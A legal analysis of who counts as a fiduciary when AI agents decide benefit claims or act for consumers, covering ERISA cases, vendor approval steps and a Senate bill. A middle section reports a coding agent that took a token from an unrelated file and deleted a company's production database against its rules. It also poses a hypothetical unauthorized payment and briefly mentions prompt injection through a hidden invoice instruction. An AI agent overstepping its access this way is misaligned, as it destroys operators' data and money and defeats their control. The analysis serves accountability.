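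Finally, someone has to check what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If the agent's proposal lapses, it cannot take effect without her, but if it takes effect after 24 hours, the agent decides every claim she doesn't reach. Treating silence as approval does not always defeat the deployer's case. In *Teets*, the new rate applied to everyone who stayed in the fund, and the court found no fiduciary. But those savers could leave later without a fee, whereas the stroke patient cannot undo a week at home by objecting afterwards.

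Cigna says its medical directors would overturn a PxDx denial on appeal if they received information showing that the service was necessary. An appeal is valuable but a poor substitute for a real approval step. The denial stands unless the patient knows she can appeal, finds the evidence and pursues the appeal while she is ill.

McDermott Will & Schulte's *AI in employer-sponsored group health plans* recommends that plans require a human clinician to review and "ultimately" decide any claim denial. The law firm, which represents Cigna in *Kisting-Leung*, also advises plans to demand disclosure of how an administrator tests and audits its AI. The second recommendation matters because the first may not achieve much alone, since the people who clicked and submitted PxDx denials were also clinicians.

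### Could a vendor just add a button?

A vendor might read these cases and add an approval step that nobody takes seriously, hoping to shift fiduciary status to the person who approves. Whether this would work depends largely on whom the approver works for.

Approval by the deployer's own employee leaves the decision with the deployer. Cigna would have been exercising authority over claims whether its doctors or its software decided them. If the plan promised that a qualified person would decide, a nominal approval could even make the deployer's position worse, as it did for Cigna.

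The vendor has a better chance of avoiding fiduciary status if the approver works for the plan. Suppose it sends each proposed denial to the employer's benefits manager with the complete file, gives her a week, and lets her refuse without penalty. She approves them all without reading anything. The test in *Teets* and *Rozo* is whether the customer *could* reject the provider's decision, and neither court asked how carefully employers had considered each new rate. Under that test, the vendor would probably not be a fiduciary for the denials. The Second Circuit's rejection of the rubber-stamp argument in *Tocker* would also help the vendor.

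Workers would still have a fiduciary in that case, because the benefits manager is one herself if she has the final authority to grant or deny claims. Approving denials without reading them would be hard to defend as prudent. But she may know far less about rehabilitation than the vendor, and she probably has far less money to pay for the harm.

Suppose the vendor sends her 3,000 denials every afternoon and she has two hours to review them. She has 2.4 seconds for each, twice what Cigna's doctors allegedly spent, and any she misses take effect at midnight. The vendor could argue that she can reject any denial without penalty. A court that followed *Rozo* could reply that the manager had no real opportunity to reject the proposals when they arrived, because the vendor had left her too little time to read them. This would extend *Rozo*, which involved a surrender charge rather than an impossible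 workload, but it fits Benton's focus on what the customer could actually do at the time. Calling the agent "advisory" in the contract would not help the vendor much either, since the label "purely ministerial" did not settle *IT Corporation*.

However, a person who approves an action quickly may still have made the decision. A plan's committee might spend a month working out when it will pay for inpatient rehabilitation, write a detailed rule, and then approve the resulting payments in seconds. The committee made its decision when it adopted the rule. Requiring it to reconsider every file would add expense but no further judgment, and would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

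Under these cases, a vendor can therefore fairly safely avoid fiduciary status by giving the customer an informed chance to reject each proposal without penalty, even if the customer never uses it. *Kisting-Leung* does not change this, because it is one trial judge's ruling on allegations against a company that was already a fiduciary. A court could change it by asking whether the customer considered the proposals, as well as whether it could have refused them. That would make a vendor's status depend partly on how diligent its customers are, which the vendor may be unable to see. It would be fairer to apply such a rule only to vendors that knew, perhaps from their own logs, that nobody was reading what the agent proposed.

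## Deciding who answers for the agent's decisions

When an agent, rather than a person at the plan, decides a claim, someone still has to answer for the decision. The candidates usually include the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent on it, the administrator that runs it and the employee who gave it the task. A few scholars would add the agent itself.

### Could the agent be the fiduciary?

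Under current US law, an AI agent could not itself be a fiduciary, because the U.S. Code's definition of "person" leaves out software. General agency law also excludes software. It defines an agent as a person who acts for someone else and owes that person loyalty, so the term "AI agent" can mislead. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

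Someone could set up a company whose only business was to run an agent, and a company is a "person". But then the company would be the fiduciary and the agent would be its property.

Some scholars want the law to change. Zhaoyi Li, in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, proposes that AI systems sit on company boards as independent directors, with duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Boards have trouble finding truly independent directors, and Li argues that term limits, external audits and fuller disclosure have not solved the problem. She draws on Eugene Volokh's article on AI judges, which argues that society needs compassionate judgment rather than compassionate judges. Similarly, she thinks it matters less whether an AI system fits the theory of a fiduciary than whether it achieves what fiduciary law is meant to achieve. Li concedes that such systems can be biased and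 opaque, can handle ethical dilemmas badly, and might dominate a board's discussions, so she wants them to work alongside human directors.

Li's argument, like ERISA's functional test, looks at what the actor does, so it may appeal to anyone who accepts such a test. But ERISA's test identifies who owes a duty, and Li's argument is mostly about who could perform one well. Performing well doesn't make something a useful defendant. A calculator is more reliable than a clerk, but suing it would achieve nothing. An AI director's independence is also doubtful, because somebody would have to choose the model, write its instructions and decide which documents it sees. That kind of control mattered to the Department of Labor, which let SunAmerica earn extra fees from its program's advice largely because an outside expert controlled the method.

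Adrian McCullagh objects that AI systems lack legal personality, the status that allows someone to hold rights and owe duties. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), they therefore cannot give legal assent, hold property, take on fiduciary obligations or bear responsibility. This correctly describes current law, but it doesn't refute Li's proposal that legislators change it. Legislatures gave legal personality to corporations, which don't have minds either. McCullagh's point about property is harder to answer. Section 409 makes a fiduciary repay the plan's losses, but an agent has no money, so removal is the only one of ERISA's main remedies that would work on software.

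In *AI and trusteeship*, Lloyd Brown argues from English trust law that trustees can use AI for operational work such as keeping records, but cannot delegate their discretion to it. The Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees delegate some functions, but only to legal persons who can take responsibility. Brown also argues that trusteeship takes human judgment. In one of his examples, a man left 46/80ths of his estate to his wife and the rest to five other people. The estate included nearly all the shares in a company that owned a luxury hotel. Giving the wife's heir 46/80ths of the shares would have given him control of the company, and so more than 46/80ths of the value. The fair solution was to sell the shares on the open market. Brown thinks current AI cannot make decisions like this.

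Judgments about the value of a controlling stake are probably not beyond current AI. Such a stake is worth more per share, which is a standard point in valuing companies, and a current language model would very likely raise it. A rule based on what AI cannot judge would also go out of date quickly. Brown's argument about delegation is better because it doesn't depend on how good the software is.

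Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for US trusts. Most states have adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that lets a trustee delegate investment decisions to an "agent". The trustee must choose the agent carefully, set the scope of its work and review that work periodically. The Act does not define "agent" or require one to be human, so Palkowski argues that an AI system can probably be one.

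But the Act also requires the agent to use reasonable care, and software cannot owe that duty to anyone. Palkowski cites a Pennsylvania decision that a trustee who delegates properly is not responsible for the agent's investment decisions. If the agent were only a program, a trustee who delegated properly would not be responsible for its decisions, and neither would anyone else. It makes more sense to say that the trustee can delegate to the company that runs the program.

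Robert Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that no person or autonomous thing should run a business unless the law can impose duties on it and hold it accountable. He doesn't rule out AI managers, but he would have a firm's owners contract for fiduciary duties, approve specific matters themselves, monitor the AI and keep the power to remove it. In an earlier paper, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2025), he wrote that the law could make AI a legal person, as it did with business firms.

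Rhee's objection is the best of these, because it would apply even to a perfect model and would still matter after Congress changed the definition of "person". Suppose Congress let a claims agent be a fiduciary, and the agent's maker gave it $50,000 in assets. If the agent misread a plan and paid $600,000 in bills for an ineligible child, the plan would recover a twelfth of its loss unless it could also sue the companies behind the agent. Congress could require insurance, but the deployer would presumably pay the premiums, and making the deployer directly liable would be simpler.

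### Who controls what

Several companies may be involved in building or using one agent. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, sorts them into developer, deployer and user, but warns that "developer" is too vague, since a model maker, an application company and even the customer can all do development work. For deciding fiduciary status, asking what each company controls is more useful than sorting them by these labels.

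Suppose a developer trains a general language model. A software company builds a claims agent on it and sells it to a third-party administrator, which connects the agent to a health plan's files and bank account. A supervisor tells the agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and it denies coverage for the stroke patient's third week of rehabilitation.

| What someone controls | Who usually controls it | What it might affect | Is it authority over the plan? |
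|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | How the model weighs thin evidence | Rarely |
| System instructions | The software company, the administrator or both | What "medically necessary" means | Yes, if they settle what the plan covers |
| Tools and permissions | The administrator | Whether the denial takes effect without a person | Yes |
| Defaults and ranking | The software company | What happens when a record is missing, and which option appears first | Sometimes |
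| The goal | The supervisor | How many claims the agent closes, and how fast | Sometimes |

A fiduciary must have authority over the plan's management, money or administration, and making a choice that affected the result isn't enough. The actuary's assumptions in *Mertens* affected a pension plan, but the actuary was not a fiduciary. So the developer isn't a fiduciary just because the way it trained the agent affected this denial.

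System instructions can easily amount to such authority. An administrator that tells the agent to approve inpatient care only for patients who cannot safely live at home has interpreted the plan, as United Behavioral Health did in its guidelines. If the software company wrote that instruction and the administrator could read and change it, the administrator has adopted it. By the reasoning in *Teets* and *Rozo*, the software company would then probably not be a fiduciary for it. But software companies often keep their instructions secret. An administrator can't reject an instruction it can't see, so the software company would have trouble arguing that somebody else had interpreted the plan.

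A default works much the same way. If a physician's note is missing, the agent could ask for it or deny the claim. An engineer at the software company may have picked denial in an afternoon, for every customer, and that choice determines the outcome of every incomplete file. Ranking matters when a person makes the final choice. If the agent always lists home therapy first and reviewers nearly always take the first option, whoever ordered the list has considerable influence. That influence alone does not amount to authority, though, as long as the reviewers can really choose something else.

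An agent's permissions determine whether its answer is a draft or a decision. In Brinsa's example, someone asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The company has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's builder has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the reply discloses private information, the disclosure can't be traced to any single instruction. In a benefit plan, the administrator normally grants the permissions, which is one reason the administrator will usually be a fiduciary, even if another company is one too.

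The supervisor's goal may only set a workload, such as "clear the backlog by Friday," which does not change what the plan covers. But a goal like "get denials up to 20%" sets a policy about claims. If the supervisor had the power to set that policy, she might personally be a fiduciary, along with her employer.

### Does the developer owe the user anything?

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers can be fiduciaries for people who use their AI assistants over weeks or months. A developer keeps control over the assistant's behavior, memory and persona, and how it uses that control affects the user's time, mental health and ability to make decisions. Users cannot inspect the training or check whose interests it serves. They also come to rely on the developer as they tell the assistant more about themselves.

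Lange accepts that discretionary control over someone's interests isn't sufficient to make one a fiduciary, because employers have it over their employees without being their fiduciaries. He thinks the difference is an undertaking, an express or implied commitment that one person makes to act in another's interest and that the other reasonably relies on. In his view, a developer makes this commitment by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user. Terms of service that deny the commitment would not necessarily undo it.

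The strength of the undertaking depends on what the assistant is for, how much it invites users to disclose and how long the developer expects them to keep using it. A general assistant that someone has customized and used for months would qualify. The developer would then owe loyalty and care, good faith when revising the assistant, and candour about the changes. If the developer trained the assistant to keep people talking in order to earn more, Lange would call that a breach of loyalty even if no user were harmed, just as a trustee commits a breach by putting trust money into her own business, even if the business does well.

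When several companies are involved, each one's duties depend on what it controls. A company that sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and a company that monitors and revises the assistant owes care and good faith in doing so. Lange leaves open who owes what when people run an open model on their own computers.

One reply is that designing a product for millions of people does not give the developer power over any particular person's affairs. The law firm ZwillGen points out that developers choose training incentives long before any client uses the system, and says that developers today have no inherent fiduciary relationship with end users. Unlike a trustee who holds a particular child's money, a developer that makes its model more cautious does not know that the stroke patient exists.

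Parts of this reply are weak. A developer that hosts its model can still make choices about it after the user arrives. The number of people affected is not a good defence either, since the Sixth Circuit rejected a similar one in *Tiara Yachts*. But in that case Blue Cross had allegedly spent each plan's own money, while a developer that retrains a model has not decided anyone's claim or handled anyone's account. The developer is more like Blue Cross in *DeLuca*, which negotiated prices for a broad range of customers, so ERISA's general definition of a fiduciary probably doesn't cover it. Congress seems to have assumed this when it wrote a special provision to make developers of certified investment models fiduciaries.

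Lange might not object. He offers the duties he proposes as a guide to how developers should organize themselves, not as a basis for individual lawsuits, and he limits them to extended relationships partly because of earlier criticism of proposals to make all digital platforms fiduciaries. His account would do little to protect the stroke patient, who has never used the claims agent or relied on it. ERISA protects her because the plan covers her.

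A developer could still become a fiduciary if its role went beyond development. If it ran the plan's claims agent itself, it would also be the deployer. It might also qualify if an administrator asked it to tune a model to approve fewer borderline claims and let it decide which claims were borderline, or if its monitoring system could permanently cancel individual payments that looked suspicious. In each case, it would be a fiduciary only for those acts.

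### How fiduciaries can share the work

Hiring an AI vendor often doesn't transfer responsibility from the employer to the vendor, though the employer may assume it does. Section 402 of ERISA, titled *Establishment of plan* in the U.S. Code, gives a plan's named fiduciaries authority over its whole operation and administration. They remain responsible for all of it unless they delegate part of the work in a way that ERISA recognizes.

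Section 405(c), in the U.S. Code's *Liability for breach of co-fiduciary*, sets the rules for most work. The plan document has to provide a procedure for naming another person to carry out a fiduciary responsibility. A named fiduciary that follows the procedure is generally not liable for what that person does, but it is still liable if it was careless or disloyal in setting up the procedure, choosing the person or keeping the person on. If the document has no such procedure, then under the Department of Labor's 1975 bulletin, handing over the work does not relieve the named fiduciary of any liability.

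Section 405(c) does not cover control of plan assets, which a named fiduciary can delegate only to an "investment manager". Section 3(38) limits investment managers to registered investment advisers, banks and certain insurance companies. The manager must have the power to manage, buy or sell plan assets, and must acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary. Under section 402(c)(2), a plan may also let its fiduciaries hire advisers, but the fiduciaries still make the decisions.

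| How the plan uses an AI vendor | What ERISA requires | What the named fiduciary still answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Buys software that its own staff run | A prudent choice | Every fiduciary decision |
| Hires the vendor as an adviser | A plan that allows it | Every fiduciary decision, including whether to follow the advice |
| Has the vendor decide claims | A procedure in the plan document | Choosing the vendor, the procedure and keeping the vendor on |
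| Has the vendor invest plan money | A registered adviser, bank or qualified insurer that acknowledges its status in writing | Choosing and monitoring the vendor |
| Names the agent itself to decide | Nothing would be enough, since software is not a "person" | Every fiduciary decision |

Suppose a startup's agent invests $10 million for a retirement plan, but the startup has not registered as an investment adviser. The startup is a fiduciary because it controls plan assets, even if it disclaims that role in its contract. But the employer's named fiduciary has not passed on its responsibility, because the startup would first have to register and acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary. If the agent carelessly loses $1 million, the plan may be able to recover from both the startup and the named fiduciary.

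Even after a proper handover, a fiduciary is liable under section 405(a) for another fiduciary's breach if it knowingly took part in the breach or helped to hide it, enabled the breach by failing in its own duties, or knew about the breach and made no reasonable effort to fix it. An employer's committee risks enabling a breach if it never asks how often the administrator's agent makes mistakes. If the committee reads the error reports but does not act on them, it may have known about a breach and failed to try to fix it.

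Section 405(a) applies only to the breach of another *fiduciary*. When an administrator's agent wrongly denies a claim, any breach is the administrator's own, so the administrator can't excuse itself by saying it failed to notice what its software was doing.

Fiduciaries also have to monitor those they appoint. The Department of Labor's bulletin calls for reviews "at reasonable intervals" but does not prescribe one procedure. *Monitoring the Activities of a Plan Fiduciary Committee* (Altholz, 2025) traces the duty to prudence and notes that it existed in some form before the Supreme Court stated it in *Tibble* in 2015. Company directors who choose a plan's fiduciaries have this duty too, but under the bulletin they are responsible only for choosing and retaining them, apart from any liability under section 405(a).

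In PLANSPONSOR's *AI Enters ERISA’s Document-Heavy World, Promising Benefits and Revealing Risks*, David Tracey, who represents plaintiffs in fiduciary cases, says a fiduciary can use AI systems, as with outside investment advisers, but has to question what they recommend. Marcia Wagner, a benefits lawyer, adds that plans will need to review their contracts with service providers that use AI.

A yearly review may be reasonable for a human claims department, which changes slowly. It is less likely to be enough for an agent, because the vendor may replace the model several times between reviews. The employer could require the vendor to report each change, and rerun a fixed set of old claims through the new version. This would also help the employer show that it had chosen carefully, which Palkowski thinks is harder when trustees cannot see how a system reaches its decisions.

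### When the agent exceeds its instructions

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the most detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential problem.

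Without being asked, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses and did not know the token could also delete data. Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

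Crane says the agent had explicit safety rules. When he asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. The rule it quoted covered "git commands", which manage versions of code, so the deletion may have broken the rule's purpose rather than its wording. A model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but nobody disputes what the agent did.

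The next day, rental customers arrived to collect cars, but PocketOS's clients had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Mahmoud Abdelwahab later reported for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company had recovered all the data. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that tokens limited to a single project existed, but admits that Railway had not made it obvious which kind to choose. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

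The same thing could happen with a benefit plan's money, although no plan was involved here. Suppose an administrator has an agent test its payment system and tells it never to send a real payment. The agent finds an old token for a health plan's bank account and, to clear an error message, sends $40,000 to a hospital that the plan owes nothing.

The payment would probably not be an exercise of discretion. The instructions permitted only one outcome, no payment, and the agent paid anyway, so this looks more like the clerk's "power to err" in *IT Corporation*. The answer could change if the administrator told the agent not to interpret doubtful plan terms but saw it doing so every week and let the results stand, because the administrator's real practice would then be to have the agent interpret them.

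Control of plan assets, by contrast, requires neither discretion nor, on the face of the text, intent. Software cannot exercise control in the legal sense, so either the administrator did or nobody did. The administrator could argue that it did not, because the software acted against its orders. But in *Guyan*, the Sixth Circuit treated an administrator's ability to misuse plan money as evidence of control, even though the administrator's contract forbade the misuse. Employers also often have to answer for employees who do their assigned work in a forbidden way. It would be odd if a company could avoid that responsibility by replacing the employee with software.

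Brinsa observes that the PocketOS agent broke its rules but never exceeded its access. He also reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objects to treating AI tools as independent actors and says audit trails have shown that supposedly runaway systems were doing as they were told. The PocketOS agent did not do as it was told, but the case still supports Ferguson's objection, because the company had chosen the agent, given it the task and stored the token where it could find it. Ferguson's remarks aren't law, and benefit plans are not his agency's main business.

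The best opposing argument, that nobody can guard a power they don't know they have, supports finding that the administrator acted carefully, not that it lacked control. A fiduciary owes the plan its losses only if it breached a duty. An administrator might have breached none if its bank had told it that the token could only view balances, but leaving live payment tokens in files its agents could read would be much harder to defend.

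Timing could also be a problem, because ERISA does not hold fiduciaries liable for breaches from before they became fiduciaries, and unused power over plan assets does not make someone a fiduciary. A software contractor with no other role in the plan could argue that its only carelessness was leaving the token in the file, before the agent had moved any money and so before the contractor was a fiduciary. The plan could reply that the contractor was also careless in letting the agent run unsupervised when it made the payment. An ordinary claims administrator could rarely make the contractor's argument, since it is already a fiduciary for the account.

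Other companies in the chain are less likely to be fiduciaries. Railway carried out a request that included a valid token, as a bank carries out a payment order. Cursor and Anthropic shaped how the agent behaved, but neither assigned the task or stored the token. They might be liable for a defective product or for exaggerating its safety, but those claims would not require a fiduciary relationship.

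If an outsider hijacks the agent, such as by hiding instructions in a hospital's invoice, the outsider exercises control. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, McCullagh finds that developers and deployers are ordinarily liable for hacked systems only if they contributed to the risk, mainly through poor security or failures of control. He thinks this leaves some victims without a remedy and suggests strict liability or compulsory insurance. A benefit plan would be somewhat better off than most victims, because an administrator that was already a fiduciary would owe it a duty to guard its money carefully.

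## Consumer agents outside benefit plans

Most AI agents work for consumers, for example by shopping or answering email, and ERISA does not apply to them. If an agent books a traveler a worse hotel because the hotel pays the deployer a commission, any duty of loyalty has to come from another source of law. Courts can recognize new fiduciary relationships case by case under the common law. A bill before the US Senate would impose duties on consumer agents by statute.

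### Dots, Muse and Alexa for Shopping

OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "an extension of you". A user connects a dot to her apps, gives it goals and defines what it may do on its own. She can also write custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A dot may also look for ways to help without an instruction. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, reads the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once she approves.

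Dots, OpenAI's AI agents, can spend money, but for now the user has to approve each purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a digital wallet that hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. This is a better approval step than many in claims departments, because people spending their own money have a good reason to read the screen. But the screen doesn't show them what the agent left out, such as a shop it never searched. Steele adds that the goal is to eventually give the agents more control.

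A dot can do a lot without buying anything. For example, it can sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help pages, a separate feature lets US users connect financial accounts so that ChatGPT can review their balances and spending, but reviewing an account is not the same as controlling the money in it.

OpenAI's cheapest personal plan that includes Dots costs $20 a month (Bonifacic 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*), and the Pro plan starts at $100 (Keverenge 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). A company that earns its money from subscriptions has less reason to steer its users than one that earns commissions. But OpenAI has also announced advertising in ChatGPT (Owens and Law 2026, *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*). Advertising gives the company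 a second group of customers to please, though that doesn't mean advertisers influence what a dot recommends.

*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents Meta's assistant, Muse, as Dots' main competitor. Muse acts for people as well as answering their questions, according to *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026). Vogel, who runs the AI governance organization EqualAI, also reports that a security researcher found a flaw in Muse's Mac app in September that malware already on a computer could have used to hijack the assistant. Meta quickly fixed the flaw. Meta earns most of its money from advertisers, so it has a stronger reason than OpenAI to let them influence its agent.

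Amazon's conflict of interest is the easiest to see. Its Alexa for Shopping agent, introduced in May 2026, uses a shopper's purchase history, preferences and audio data to recommend products and generate purchases. It took over an earlier feature, "Buy for Me", which let shoppers buy from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon's app. Amazon sells its own products and carries advertising, and it can collect data even when the shopper buys from a competitor. Amazon does not tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, according to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

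A consumer agent can fail its user without being disloyal. Vogel describes an investor, Jason Yeh, who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. Nothing suggests that Instinct's maker gained from the booking. Yeh could complain without fiduciary law that the assistant was careless or did something he had not authorized. Fiduciary law would add much more when an agent did exactly what its deployer wanted.

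### What a common-law court would look for

Some relationships are always fiduciary, such as a lawyer's with a client. In other cases a court looks at the facts. The tests vary, but a court usually asks whether one person undertook to act in a second person's interest, whether the second trusted the first to do so, and how much power this gave the first over the second's affairs.

The nearest established relationship is agency, in which an agent acts for a principal and under the principal's control. Owens and Law of the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, want AI agents to follow the same rules as human agents. A real estate agent, for example, generally can't represent both the buyer and the seller without their consent, because the buyer wants a low price and the seller wants a high one. By the same reasoning, an AI travel agent should look for the cheapest flight that fits the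 traveler's criteria, whatever the airlines offer to pay its deployer.

Genasci Smith and colleagues agree about the goal but doubt that courts will impose the duty without new legislation. Agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. A user may control her dot, but she does not control OpenAI, the only one of the two that could owe her a duty.

This is a good argument about agency, but agency is not the only fiduciary relationship. A trustee, for example, does not take orders from the child whose money she manages. In *Hodgkinson v. Simms* (1994), decided by the Supreme Court of Canada, an accountant had advised a client to invest in tax-sheltered apartment buildings without revealing that the developers were also paying him. The client made each investment himself and lost heavily when property prices fell. The majority held that the accountant was a fiduciary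 on the facts, because the client had reasonably relied on him for disinterested advice. The dissenting judges thought that the client had kept too much power over his own decisions for the accountant to be a fiduciary.

That decision does not bind US courts, but Marks thinks they can already do something similar for AI. His test looks at a system's marketing, design and self-presentation, and at how users actually rely on it. Common-law courts have long used this kind of factual inquiry for new relationships. Marks describes a spectrum from systems that a company deliberately markets in a role fiduciaries have traditionally filled, such as financial adviser, to systems that users credit with an authority never claimed for them.

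Marks would place the duties on the deployer and limit them to what the system undertook to do. A company that offers a "doctor bot" would not take on all of a physician's obligations, but it would owe users loyalty, which rules out self-dealing, kickbacks and exploiting their emotional dependence. It would also owe care, at the level of competence the system was built to have and can achieve, and would have to keep what users tell the system confidential.

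He has to explain why a proposal similar to his failed. More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries". A platform would have owed its users loyalty, care and confidentiality, and could have passed their data only to companies that accepted similar rules (Goodman 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). The idea attracted a lot of academic attention but never became law. Marks argues that platforms were a poor fit because they lacked three things fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, real delegation by users, and vulnerability that comes from trust.

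Agents fit the fiduciary role better than social networks, which people scroll through without asking them to do anything. Someone who tells one of OpenAI's Dots to find a cheaper internet plan has given it a task and the access to carry it out. But a general assistant's purpose is less well defined. OpenAI says that Dots can "handle everything", which makes it hard to say what the company has undertaken to do. A court could assess each task separately, much as ERISA's fiduciary test applies to each act separately.

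Marks also discusses a later, different approach by Balkin and Ian Ayres, who call AI systems "risky agents without intentions". Because software has no intentions for a court to examine, they would apply objective standards of conduct, including fiduciary standards when an AI system performs a fiduciary's functions. Marks objects that this assumes we already know when a function is fiduciary, which is the harder question. ERISA contains a short list of fiduciary functions, but nobody has written one for consumer agents.

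### Terms of service

Disclaimers could matter more here than under ERISA, which voids most of them. At common law, a fiduciary relationship depends partly on an undertaking, so terms stating that the company is nobody's agent are some evidence that it did not undertake to act for the user. The user could cite advertisements that promised an assistant devoted to her interests as evidence that it did. She is much more likely to have read those than the terms.

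Marks would not let a company avoid these duties through standard terms that users can't negotiate. He considers it opportunistic to cultivate the level of trust given to a fiduciary while disclaiming a fiduciary's responsibility. His rule would still allow real agreements. If a user tells her agent to book a particular airline because she likes it, and the deployer clearly explains that the airline pays a commission, the booking does not seem to betray her.

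### When reliance and discretion disagree

Marks's test depends heavily on reliance, while most of ERISA's test depends on discretion or control. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as a money coach that is always on the customer's side. A retired woman talks to it every day for a year and follows its suggestions. It then suggests moving her $50,000 in savings from an account that pays 4.2% to one at a partner bank that pays 3.4%, and the bank pays the company $300 for the referral. She reads the suggestion and makes the transfer herself, which costs her $400 a year in interest.

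If fiduciary status depended on discretion, the company would owe her no loyalty, because it controlled nothing and she could have refused without penalty, like the savers in *Teets*. Under Marks's test, the company would very probably be a fiduciary, because it advertised the coach as loyal and designed it for people to rely on. The referral fee is the kind of kickback that his duty of loyalty would forbid.

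Reliance is the better test here. Her freedom to refuse would have protected her only if she had a reason to doubt the advice, and the company had spent a year encouraging her not to doubt it. In ERISA, Congress also made paid investment advice a separate basis for fiduciary status, alongside discretion.

But a test based on reliance can miss cases that a test based on discretion would catch. Suppose the woman's phone came with an agent that chooses a new electricity supplier for her every January, and she accepted it with one tap. A court looking for trust might find very little, because she has since forgotten about the agent and the company never encouraged her to confide in it. Yet the agent commits her to a contract every year, and she is less likely to notice a bad choice than someone who reads each recommendation.

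Reliance is also harder for a company to predict than discretion, which it can determine from the agent's instructions and permissions. Two customers could have different rights against the same company because one checks every suggestion and the other checks none. A court could avoid this by asking how a reasonable customer would have relied on the product, though the customer's actual reliance would then matter less than Marks proposes. Courts should probably accept either ground, testing for discretion when an agent acts and for reasonable reliance when it only advises.

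### A duty modeled on ERISA

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to make developers and deployers fiduciaries, using ERISA's phrase "to the extent" to limit the status. A company would be a fiduciary only when an agent under its control acts with authority that a user has delegated, and only within that delegation. They would begin with sectors such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe duties of this kind. The companies would have to:

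- disclose referral fees and other commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- keep the agent from steering users toward the company's own or its partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use;
- obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

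The rule on steering would cover a travel-booking agent that reserves an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. The rule on data could be broken even when the user loses nothing. A lawyer who trades stocks on a client's information is disloyal even if the client isn't harmed, and the Stanford brief would apply the same principle to a company that gathers competitive intelligence from purchases its agent makes for users. Amazon, for example, would have to be careful with what it learns when its agent buys from a competitor's website.

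Marks would make only the deployer responsible, so the brief covers more companies. One reason to include developers is that if a developer trained its model to prefer the developer's own products, a deployer might never notice, and the user certainly wouldn't. But the duty depends on control of the agent, and a developer that only sells access to a model usually doesn't control the agents other companies build on it. The two proposals may therefore differ less in practice than they appear to.

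The brief uses ERISA's phrase but leaves out its requirement of discretion. An agent acts with delegated authority whether it buys a particular book for $18 or chooses a birthday present. The duty of loyalty would matter mostly when the agent chooses the present, because an order for a particular book leaves a company little room to be disloyal.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026. He introduced it on July 21 as S. 5051, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Genasci Smith and colleagues still called it a discussion draft in August. The details below come from the June draft. Based on the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's description, the introduced bill has the same main parts.

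A draft US Senate bill would let people use agents of their choice on large online platforms, defined as those that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These platforms would have to provide an interface through which an agent could manage a user's purchases, posts and account settings on the same terms as the user. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove it from the register for violations.

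The draft could change how some financial firms treat agents, since it covers personal finance services as well as shops and social networks. Vogel reports that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, refuses to let unvetted outside agents into the bank, and that Schwab is blocking unauthorized ones.

In return for access, the agent would have duties that the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office calls "fiduciary-like". It could not manage a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent to her detriment, causes her foreseeable harm, or goes against her directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. It would also have to protect her data, keep real-time records of what it did for her, and get her express permission before handing its authority to another agent.

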